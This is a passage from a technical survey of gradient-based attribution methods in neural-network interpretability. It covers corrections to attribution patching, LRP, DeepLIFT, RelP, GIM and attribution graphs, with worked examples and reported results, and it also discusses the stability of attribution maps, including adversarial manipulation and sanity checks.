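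The text of the paper says that a single correction reduces the top-five error for attention heads by 72–90%, but in the results above the reduction is 34% for IOI in GPT-2, 57% for IOI in Llama and 4% for the factual task in Pythia. The 72–90% range matches a different measure in the appendix, the median reduction over all heads. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the median error over all heads fell from 5.4% to 0.5%. That measure counts every head equally, and the linear estimate is already good for most of them. Researchers usually care most about the few heads with large effects, where the errors are larger.

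The correction barely changes the ranking of heads as a whole, but it moves a few heads a lot. For IOI in GPT-2, the rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after. One head that detects repeated names had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, while the correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so the workflow would have flagged it. On Greater-Than in GPT-2, attribution patching found 70.1% of the five most important heads on average, while a single correction found 72.5% and five steps found 83.2%.

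Zhang and Wang also report that their correction beats AtP*. On a smaller set of prompts in Pythia-410M, the error for heads was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP* and 1.0% with the correction. But they had to write their own version of AtP*, and they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients where a patch changes a component's activation region. Kramár and colleagues instead remove each layer in turn, so the comparison may not test AtP* as it was designed. This is less of a concern for GIM, another method that alters the backward pass, because Zhang and Wang followed its public code.

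Gradient estimates may need little correction when the components are very small. Zhang and Wang used a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions) to divide GPT-2's residual stream into about 2500 active features at each of two layers. The correction reduced the average error by 81% at one layer and 86% at the other, but the uncorrected estimates already correlated with the measured effects at 0.9999 and 0.9996.

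### Learning corrections from a few exact patches

Each exact patch also shows the error of the estimate it replaces. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use these errors to correct the estimates for components they haven't patched. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on two patterns. Many components have errors of the same sign on a single prompt, and each component tends to have similar errors across prompts for the same task. The errors are also concentrated in a few components, four of which accounted for 80% of the total in a test on GPT-2.

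For a single prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Compute attribution patching estimates for all components.
2. Sort the components by the size of their estimates, divide them into equal groups and patch a few from each group exactly.
3. Take the median error in this sample and add it to the estimates of all unmeasured components.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches for the components with the largest estimates.

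For example, if five sampled components have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.60, the median is 0.03, and an estimate of 0.10 for an unmeasured component becomes 0.13. The one large error raises the mean to 0.144, so adding the mean instead would make most of the estimates worse.

Patches used on the sample are unavailable for the largest estimates. Zhang and colleagues prove that the net gain is the error that the best possible common shift would remove, minus the loss from estimating that shift from a sample, minus the error that the diverted patches would have removed. The method therefore helps when the remaining errors have the same sign and similar sizes.

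The correction was tested on MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with exact patches for 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer. It lowered the average error by 17–26% on IOI, factual completion and subject-verb agreement, compared with using the same running time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. Adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate doesn't change their order from most negative to most positive, so the correction improves the sizes of the estimates more than the list of important neurons.

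With many prompts, Guided-AP can learn a separate correction for each component. The researcher patches components exactly on some calibration prompts and records the errors in the estimates. The researcher then uses the typical size of each component's error to choose what to patch on a new prompt, and the mean signed error to correct the component's average effect. If a component's error is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, its average effect needs no correction, but its estimate on any single prompt is poor, so it is a good candidate for an exact patch.

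The calibration measurements must be representative. If the researcher patches a component only on prompts where its estimate is large, the errors on those prompts may be unusual, and the learned correction can make other estimates worse. In that case, Zhang and colleagues use the records only to choose which components to patch.

In experiments with attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the learned corrections reduced attribution patching's error in estimating average effects on factual completion by 75–79%, without any exact patches on the evaluated prompts. Averaging the calibration measurements without the gradient estimates gave errors 6 to 15 times as large, so the gradient is informative about each new prompt even when its estimates are consistently wrong. Calibration takes many exact patches, but Zhang and colleagues project that the corrections save more computation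 than calibration uses within a few thousand prompts. Learning which components to patch can take tens of thousands of prompts to produce a net saving.

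## Attribution rules that replace the ordinary gradient

The Hessian-vector correction and Guided-AP add a correction to the ordinary gradient. Other methods change the backward pass itself. They still carry a signal from the output back to every component in one pass, but at non-linear operations they multiply it by a coefficient from a chosen rule instead of the derivative. This takes about as much computation as attribution patching. As with the soft gates for image classifiers, the result is not the network's derivative, so it needs another justification, such as completeness or agreement with measured effects.

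### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 to find how much each pixel contributes to an image classifier's output. LRP starts with the output value, called relevance, and passes it back one layer at a time. It divides each neuron's relevance among the neuron's inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its activation. If aᵢ is an activation in one layer and wᵢⱼ its weight to neuron j in the next, the simplest rule is

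Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ] · Rⱼ

Total relevance stays constant from layer to layer, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used this property to score the attention heads of a translation model.

For example, let h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y = 2h₁ + h₂. At the input (3, 1), h₁ = 4, h₂ = 2 and y = 10.

1. The output's relevance of 10 splits into 8 for h₁ and 2 for h₂.
2. The activation of h₁ is 3 + 1, so its relevance of 8 splits into 6 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.
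3. The activation of h₂ is 3 − 1, so its relevance of 2 splits into 3 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.
4. The totals are 9 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

Gradient times input also gives 9 and 1. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, note that for linear layers this simplest rule is equivalent to gradient times input. The rule therefore has the same weakness under saturation.

Other rules depart from the gradient. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator, which reduces noise. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. If positive contributions count double, the 3 and −1 that make up h₂ become 6 and −1, its relevance splits into 2.4 and −0.4, and the totals become 8.4 and 1.6. Both results sum to 10, so keeping the total constant doesn't determine how to divide it. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers y by exactly 1, so in this case the γ-rule moves x₂'s score away from the measured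 effect.

### DeepLIFT and the chain rule

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje published in 2017, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline. Its rescale rule replaces the derivative of an activation function g with a finite slope:

[g(z) − g(z′)] / (z − z′)

Here z is the neuron's input on the actual example and z′ is its input on the baseline. In the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving x from 0 to 2 takes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its activation from 1 to 0, so the slope is 1/2. The attribution of x is 2 · 1/2 = 1, which is the full change in the output. Integrated Gradients (IG) gives the same answer but needs several backward passes.

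However, DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks that return the same output on every input:

A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

As the input moves from (0, 0) to (3, 1), both outputs rise from 0 to 1. In A, the last neuron's input rises from −1 to 1, so its slope is 1/2 and the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5. In B, the last neuron's input rises from 0 to 1, so its slope is 1. Its first hidden neuron rises from 0 to 2, so the attributions are 2 and −1. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

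The difference arises because finite slopes don't obey the chain rule in general. Multiplying and summing derivatives through the layers gives the derivative of the whole function, no matter how the network divides the calculation. Finite slopes also multiply correctly along a single chain of neurons, because (Δf/Δh) · (Δh/Δx) = Δf/Δx. But the last neuron here has two inputs that change together. Its slope describes the response to their joint change, but DeepLIFT applies it to each input separately. The slope then depends on which neuron subtracts the 1. This defect matters mainly for input features.

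### Rules for transformers

A transformer has several kinds of non-linear operation, and a rule that suits one may not suit another. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers had rules for the attention blocks but didn't redistribute relevance through the MLP blocks. The table compares three later methods, including AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues (2024), and Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), from Edin, Christensen and colleagues' *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025).

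| Operation | AttnLRP | RelP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | factor held constant | factor held constant | ordinary derivative |
| Normalization | scale held constant | scale held constant | scale held constant |
| Product of two signals | gradient halved | gradient halved in gated MLP layers | gradient halved |
| Softmax in attention | ordinary derivative | ordinary derivative, or attention weights held constant | derivative at a higher temperature |

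All three can be computed by multiplying a modified gradient by either the input or the change in activation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* uses AttnLRP in this form.

The rule for activation functions writes the output as the input times a factor and treats the factor as constant. The GELU function, for example, is x · Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the factor is Φ(x). This is the slope of the line from 0 to x, which DeepLIFT would also use with a baseline of 0. If a patch moves x from −1 to 1, the output rises by 1. The derivative at −1 gives −0.17, which has the wrong sign. The constant factor gives 0.32, which is too small but has the right sign. The constant-factor estimate would be exact if the patch set x to 0.

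A residual stream with only two entries, (3, 4), illustrates normalization. The output is the first entry divided by the vector's length, 3/5 = 0.6. The table compares estimates for three patches.

| Patch | True change | Ordinary gradient | Scale held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry to −3 | −1.20 | −0.77 | −1.20 |
| First entry to 0 | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| Second entry to 0 | +0.40 | +0.38 | 0 |

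The first patch leaves the vector's length at 5, so holding the scale constant introduces no error. This helps explain why the rule suits residual-stream patches, which can change the vector's direction a lot while leaving its length about the same. In the last row, the second entry affects the output only through the scale, so the rule misses its effect entirely. Edin and colleagues intend this, because they want to measure each component's contribution before normalization compensates for its removal. That contribution differs from the effect of patching the component.

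The rule for products halves the gradient to correct for double counting. Edin and colleagues give the example of a query Q = 4X and a key K = 5X, both computed from X = 3, so that QK = 180. Setting X to 0 lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 3 · 120 = 360 because X is counted once through the query and once through the key. Halving the gradient gives the correct answer. But if X falls only from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100, while the full gradient gives an estimate of 120 and half the gradient gives 60. In this example, halving improves the estimate only when the new value of X is below half the old one. Edin and colleagues also acknowledge that halving is too coarse when a component affects the query much more than the key.

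The available evidence for AttnLRP concerns input tokens, not agreement with activation patching. Edin and colleagues measured comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted probability after removing the tokens with the highest scores. For Llama-3.1-8B answering yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, comprehensiveness was 0.61 for AttnLRP, 0.60 for GIM, 0.40 for IG, 0.39 for gradient times input and 0.31 for DeepLIFT.

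### RelP against activation patching

RelP (relevance patching) uses the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with the LRP coefficient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it in eight models on 100 prompt pairs from the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The table gives each method's correlation with measured patching effects for four of these models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

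| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP did better than ordinary attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where attribution patching was already accurate. The implementation used no special rule for attention, so the gains came from the rules for normalization, activation functions and, in Qwen2 and Gemma2, products.

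These results are strong for most of the models, but correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. RelP was also least accurate in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, where its estimates account for only about 39% of the variation in MLP effects. One task isn't enough to tell whether the model's size or its architecture is responsible.

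### RelP and IG on individual neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared RelP with IG for finding circuits of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". They ranked the neurons on 300 sentence pairs and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others. To test a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its mean activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

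RelP recovered nearly all of the preference with about 200 neurons, fewer than IG needed. It took one backward pass, compared with ten for IG. It also did better in almost all the other comparisons, though not for the units of sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream.

Their version of RelP also holds the attention weights constant. With attention and normalization linear, the only remaining non-linearity is the product inside each gated MLP layer, which multiplies two signals computed from the same input. Doubling the input then quadruples the MLP's output. Gradient times input therefore gives twice the output, so halving the gradient restores completeness.

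RelP's advantage doesn't clearly extend to larger components. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers. In Llama 3.1, the circuits' average distance from the full model's performance was 0.08 for both RelP and ordinary edge attribution patching (EAP), and 0.10 for EAP-IG.

A more faithful circuit also doesn't show that RelP estimates each neuron's effect better. Arora and colleagues use the version of IG that estimates the effect of patching one neuron alone, but the faithfulness test replaces thousands of neurons at once.

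### GIM and joint effects

Edin and colleagues designed GIM for joint effects. They start from a form of redundancy in attention, which they call attention self-repair. Suppose a head reads two positions that hold the same information. If an ablation lowers the attention score of one position, the softmax moves its weight to the other, and the head's output barely changes. The gradient has the same problem. For the attention score aⱼ of position j, it is

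∂y/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where sₖ is the attention weight of position k and gₖ is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. If all positions with large weights have the same g, only terms with small weights remain.

GIM recomputes the softmax in the backward pass at a temperature of 2, which flattens the attention weights. For example, suppose three positions have attention scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The table shows how much the output drops when one or both of the first two scores fall to 0. The last row uses the temperature-2 weights in the formula above.

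| Quantity | One score falls | Both scores fall |
|---|---|---|
| True drop | 0.009 | 0.324 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| Estimate with flatter weights | 0.119 | 0.237 |

The flatter weights bring the joint estimate much closer to the true value, but they overestimate the effect of a single score by a factor of about 14. Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1200 instances per input, depending on the model and dataset.

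The softmax rule's contribution to GIM's success is less clear. On BoolQ, GIM's comprehensiveness averages 0.66 over the five models on which Edin and colleagues tested removing one rule at a time. The average falls to 0.47 without the normalization rule and to 0.31 without the product rule, but stays at 0.66 without the softmax rule. The softmax rule helped a little on a companion test that keeps only the highest-scoring tokens. Most of the improvement on BoolQ therefore came from the two rules that GIM shares with AttnLRP.

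### Better circuits, worse individual scores

GIM found better circuits than other gradient methods on MIB's main score, which measures how well circuits of different sizes preserve the model's performance. It averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. On a second score that ignores the signs of the attributions, GIM and EAP-IG were comparable.

Edin and colleagues also report scores for exact patching of one edge at a time in three settings. On IOI in GPT-2, exact patching scored 2.30 and GIM 2.24. In Qwen-2.5, exact patching scored 1.21 on IOI and 0.85 on multiple-choice questions, while GIM scored 2.02 and 2.47. So measuring each edge's effect exactly doesn't guarantee a good circuit.

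Zhang and Wang found the opposite when they compared GIM with the effect of patching one attention head at a time. For the five heads with the largest effects, GIM's error was significantly higher than that of attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2, the error was 55% for GIM and 18% for attribution patching. The exception was Greater-Than in GPT-2, where the error was 41% for GIM and 44% for attribution patching. GIM also found fewer of the most important heads in 17 of 18 comparisons.

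These results are compatible because a circuit test removes many components together. Two redundant edges can each have an individual effect near zero, even though the circuit needs at least one of them. A method that scores both highly greatly overestimates each edge's individual effect but keeps the circuit working, while a method that correctly estimates both effects as near zero can drop both edges and break the circuit. Edin and colleagues say the right choice depends on whether the perturbation would change several interacting attention scores, and they concede that GIM assumes it always does.

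The difference in aims may not explain the whole gap. Zhang and Wang describe changing only the softmax, so their version of GIM may not have included the other two rules. In a separate test on Pythia-410M that covered all heads instead of the top five, GIM's error was 2.6% and attribution patching's was 4.4%.

Researchers who want a good circuit can also train for it directly. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues learn a ranking of components by testing subsets of random size during training. Their method scored 5.6 on MIB's hidden test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

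### Attribution graphs in replacement models

Attribution graphs apply the idea of holding factors constant to a whole model. Ameisen and colleagues described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replace the MLP layers of a language model with cross-layer transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate the MLP outputs using a small number of active units. The units, which the literature calls features, are often easier to interpret than neurons. To build the graph for one prompt:

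1. Run the original model and store its attention weights and normalization scales. Hold these constant in the replacement model.
2. Add the difference between each MLP output and its imitation as a constant error term, so that the replacement gives the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. For each pair of active units, multiply the earlier unit's activation by the total weight of its direct paths to the later one. This gives the strength of the edge between them.
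4. Remove the units and edges that contribute little to the output.

When the attention weights and scales are held constant, the input to a later unit is a weighted sum of earlier activations. Suppose this input is t = (4a − b)/5, with a = 2 and b = 3, so that t = 1. Gradient times activation scores a at 4/5 · 2 = 1.6. Setting a to 0 in the replacement model lowers t from 1 to −0.6, a drop of 1.6. Because t is linear in a, the gradient and the intervention agree exactly for a patch of any size.

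This agreement covers only the direct effect on the later unit's input. If the unit applies a ReLU, its activation falls by 1, not 1.6. Effects that pass through other units cross further non-linearities. Arora and colleagues isolate direct effects in their neuron circuits by stopping the gradient at the MLP layers in between. Their circuits were more faithful when they chose edges by direct effects rather than total effects.

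A score that is exact for the replacement model can still be wrong for the original. In the original, removing a would also change the normalization scale. If the scale fell from 5 to 4, t would be −0.75 and the drop would be 1.75. The heads might also attend to different positions, and the graph doesn't show why they attended where they did. Above all, the two models can produce the same output on a prompt and still respond differently when someone changes a unit, because the error terms stay constant in the replacement, while the original's MLP layers would recompute their outputs.

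The error terms can also contain much of what the model uses. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built circuits in Pythia-70M using sparse autoencoders, which leave similar errors. Removing the residual-stream error terms severely disrupted performance, while removing those for the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

Researchers therefore have to test a graph by intervening on the original model. Using neurons avoids the imitation error but not the error from holding attention and normalization constant, so Arora and colleagues evaluated their circuits on the unmodified network. In one case study, they asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a constant and let the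 original model recompute everything else. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer as expected. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capital of another state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer, even though its neurons had high attribution scores.

The researchers chose a separate multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group, so some of these changes may push activations far outside their normal range. A test on one "say a capital" neuron used only multipliers from 0 to 2. On most of the 50 questions about different capitals, changing that neuron's activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

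## How stable the scores are

A circuit like the one Arora and colleagues built for the capital of Texas is of little use if rephrasing the question or changing a setting produces a very different circuit. The same is true of maps of input features. Max-sensitivity measures stability under small changes to the input, but stability also matters when the network or the settings change. A score that changes isn't necessarily wrong, because the network may really respond differently to the new input. One way to rule out a real difference in response is to keep the network's behaviour fixed.

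### Shifting every input by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that read the same images in different encodings. The second network receives each image with a constant vector m added, and its first-layer biases cancel the shift:

b₂ = b₁ − w · m

Since w · (x + m) + b₂ = w · x + b₁, the two networks have the same activations, outputs and gradients.

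For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x + 1) from one pixel x, where black is 0 and white is 1. A shift of −1 turns black into −1 and white into 0, and the bias becomes 1 + 2 = 3 to keep the output the same. The table gives the scores for a white pixel.

| Quantity | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0 |
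| Integrated Gradients (IG), baseline 0 | 2 | 0 |
| IG, black baseline | 2 | 2 |
| Drop in output when the pixel is set to 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average causal effect (ACE), range taken from the data | 1 | 1 |
| ACE, range fixed at 0 to 1 | 1 | −1 |

Gradient times input falls from 2 to 0, although the neuron's response to the pixel has not changed. Kindermans and colleagues found the same failure in a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. IG passed with a black baseline but failed with a baseline of zero, which is black in one encoding and white in the other. SmoothGrad's result matched that of the method it averaged.

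They then used a checkerboard image as the shift m. IG now failed with a uniform black baseline too, and the checkerboard appeared in the attribution map. However, this happens only because the baseline stays fixed while the input shifts. If the baseline also shifts by m, the whole path shifts with it, and IG gives the same scores for any m.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues claim that ACE passes this test, and it does when the range of interventions comes from the data, because each feature's range then moves with the feature, even under a checkerboard shift. But they also allow a fixed reference value, and in that case ACE fails just as IG does. Both families contain methods that pass and methods that fail, depending on whether the reference moves with the data. The failures occur even for the neuron above, which has only one input, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues are wrong to take them as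 a sign that other features' values bias a feature's score.

The same calculation applies inside a network. An engineer could add a constant to an attention head's output and adjust the next layers to cancel it. Activation patching and mean ablation would give the same scores as before, but zero ablation would not, because an output of zero now corresponds to a different original output.

### Small changes to an image

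In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for tiny changes to a photograph that keep the predicted class but alter the attribution map as much as possible. Their search took 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the difference between the maps. They tested the gradient, IG and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs.

The search could move the most salient region almost anywhere. In a photograph of a trailer truck, it shifted the attribution to a cloud above the truck. IG was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate. Even when random noise changed each pixel value by at most 8, less than 30% of the 1000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1000 on average, though the overall shape of the maps did not change substantially.

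In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) went further and chose the new map in advance. They altered a picture of a dog so that its map matched the map for a picture of a cat. This worked for six attribution methods, with 100 images each. Every image kept its predicted class, and the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

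Curvature explains much of this. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the class score, a small change δ in the input changes the gradient by about Hδ. For a linear model H is 0, so the gradient never changes. Ghorbani and colleagues analysed the next simplest model, g(w · x), where the relative change in each feature's gradient is

(w · δ) · g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

Many tiny changes to the input, δ, can add up in w · δ. If w has length 1 and its d entries are equal in size, changing each feature by ε in the worst direction changes w · x by ε√d. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 features, that is about 388ε.

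This model explains why high-dimensional inputs are vulnerable, but not why the maps look different. Every feature's score changes by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. The map also stays the same once the scores are rescaled to sum to 1, as Ghorbani and colleagues did. It changes only when the network has units that respond to different combinations of features. Even a function as simple as max(x₁, x₂) can produce this change. The table gives the scores of x₁ and x₂ at two neighbouring inputs, both with output 1.01.

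| Method | At (1.01, 1.00) | At (1.00, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| IG from (0, 0) | 1.01, 0 | 0, 1.01 |
| Drop when one feature is set to 0 | 0.01, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| Shapley value with baseline (0, 0) | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

The gradient and IG switch completely, while the two methods based on finite interventions barely change. Finite effects are differences between outputs, so they can change sharply only if one of those outputs does. This protection is limited, because an attacker who keeps the output for the original image fixed could still change the output for the image with a patch removed.

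Dombrowski and colleagues proved a bound on how far the gradient can turn. For two inputs p and q with the same output,

|n(p) − n(q)| ≤ |λ| · distance(p, q) ≤ βC · distance(p, q)

where n is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the largest curvature of the surface of inputs with that output, and the distance runs along this surface. The constant C depends on the weights. The bound is for networks that use softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, and β controls how sharp the bend is. A ReLU has a kink, so its curvature has no limit.

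They propose computing the map with a small β while leaving the network's predictions unchanged. In the example, max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Replacing the ReLU with softplus at β = 1 gives a gradient of (0.5025, 0.4975) at the first input and (0.4975, 0.5025) at the second, so the jump disappears. In their experiments, lowering β recovered the original maps of manipulated images and made the maps harder to attack directly. SmoothGrad was about as robust but needed many passes instead of one.

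### An unstable network or an unstable method

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that their attacks don't show the gradient to be wrong. It correctly measures the response to infinitesimal changes at both the original and the perturbed input. For example, at (1.01, 1.00), slightly raising x₁ raises max(x₁, x₂), while slightly raising x₂ has no effect. At (1.00, 1.01), the roles are reversed. The gradient changes completely between these inputs, although the function's output is 1.01 at both. It would be a mistake to conclude from the gradient at the first input that the function ignores x₂ in general.

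Running the network again can show whether the instability comes from the network or from the attribution method. At each of the two inputs, a researcher changes a feature by a small amount and measures the change in the output. If the measured changes match the two gradients, the instability comes from the network. If the user cares about a larger change, such as removing an object, the researcher should measure the effect of that change instead. If the estimate jumps while the measured effect stays the same, the method is at fault. Zhang and Wang's reliability score can suggest where to run this test, since it uses the same second derivatives that determine how fast the gradient changes.

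This check doesn't show whether a network behaves sensibly away from the data. A network can have misleading gradients and still give the same outputs on the data as a network without them, as the earlier example x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) does. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that the derivatives at right angles to the surface containing the data can be chosen freely, so someone could train a network to have misleading gradients. Small interventions that move inputs off the surface would confirm these gradients, because the gradients correctly describe the manipulated network.

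### Randomising the network

A map can also be too stable. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass. It passed the constant-shift test, but *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that its maps hardly depend on what the network has learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reset a trained network's weights to random values, starting at the output layer and working back to the input, and compared each new attribution map with the original. A second version of the test reset only one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. The paper also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of the training examples, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

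When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, gradient maps changed substantially, as did those of GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. The maps of Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same, and so did those of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by GradCAM's. When the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation's maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

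With IG and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, and the sizes of the scores still correlated with the original ones. But when the signs were included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomization began. The outline comes from multiplying by the input, which produces one even when the gradients are random.

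A map of random numbers would pass the test because it changes every time, so passing is weak evidence that a method is accurate. Failing is more informative, but Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the failures may come from the images. When a digit is the only thing in an image, the maps for a trained and a random network could both reasonably highlight it. The task confounds the comparison because it influences both the trained network and the images used for testing.

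Researchers designed tasks in which the attribution map of a random network should highlight the wrong thing. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and one network learned to classify the digit while another learned to classify the added shape, if any. A third used pairs of photographs in which only one photograph determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation's maps differed between trained and random networks and highlighted the relevant object.

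This shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on the network, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier result. Adebayo and colleagues tested the plain gradient on the same images and networks, and its maps did change when the weights were randomized. The new evidence also consists mainly of example maps that the reader has to compare by eye, and Adebayo and colleagues had shown that such comparisons are unreliable. Someone debugging an ordinary image classifier still has reason to avoid a method whose maps barely change in that test.

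More recent papers apply the same test to their own methods. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that the rank correlation for its method fell significantly as more layers of a ResNet-18 were randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also found low similarity between maps before and after randomisation. Because these results are for new methods, they don't settle the dispute over Guided Backpropagation.

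### The corruption, the metric and the ablation

In activation patching, a component's measured effect depends on where the replacement activation comes from. Suppose one component detects that a name is present, with activation a, and another detects which name it is, with activation b. Let the output be ab, with a = b = 1 on the clean prompt. If the corrupted prompt replaces the name with a different one, a stays at 1 and b becomes −1, so patching a has no effect and patching b lowers the output by 2. If the corruption replaces the name with noise and both activations become 0, patching either one lowers the output by 1. Both results are correct, but they differ because the first corruption changes only which name is present, while the second also removes the name.

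The choice of metric can change the result just as much. Suppose there are two possible answers and a component adds 2 to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers on two prompts. Removing the component lowers the probability of the right answer by 0.002 on the first prompt, where the difference falls from 8 to 6, and by 0.46 on the second, where it falls from 1 to −1. The second prompt therefore counts over 200 times as much as the first when the changes in probability are averaged, but the two count equally when the changes in logit difference are averaged.

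*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) cites Zhang and Nanda (2024) and Miller and colleagues (2024) as evidence that results can depend on the choice of perturbation. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Miller and colleagues also found that common measures of circuit faithfulness are not robust to evaluation choices.

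Méloux and colleagues corrupted the token embeddings of GPT-2 small with noise, varying its amplitude from 0.01 to 5. The discovered circuit changed with the amplitude, as expected, since the size of an intervention matters in any non-linear network. The overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2.

They also varied the settings of edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP-IG in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The table lists five settings for the Greater-Than task. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The last column is calculated from the reported circuit sizes and overlaps.

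| Method, aggregation over prompts, replacement value | Circuit error | Edges | Edges shared with the first circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, sum, mean | 0.19 | 28 | 28 |
| EAP-IG, sum, value from corrupted prompt | 0.20 | 16 | 16 |
| EAP-IG, sum, mean at each position | 0.41 | 33 | 14 |
| EAP-IG, median, value from corrupted prompt | 0.20 | 10 | 3 |
| EAP, sum, value from corrupted prompt | 0.20 | 23 | 15 |

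Using a separate mean for each position doubles the error, so the choice of ablation affects both faithfulness and which edges are selected. But low overlap between circuits can be misleading. The second circuit lies entirely inside the first, yet their Jaccard index (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) is only 0.57.

The first and fourth circuits share only three edges but have almost the same error. Different circuits might be able to do the same job, or the measure might be too coarse, since circuits with very little in common repeatedly scored 0.20. Measuring the error of an empty circuit would help decide between these explanations. On indirect object identification (IOI), the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their lack of overlap is weak evidence about how stable good circuits are.

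### Variation between prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts to separate the network's own variability from estimation error. The standard deviation of an edge's effects across prompts was often about half their mean. Because these effects were exact, they varied only because the same edge matters more for some prompts than for others. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the gradient estimate added further relative variation.

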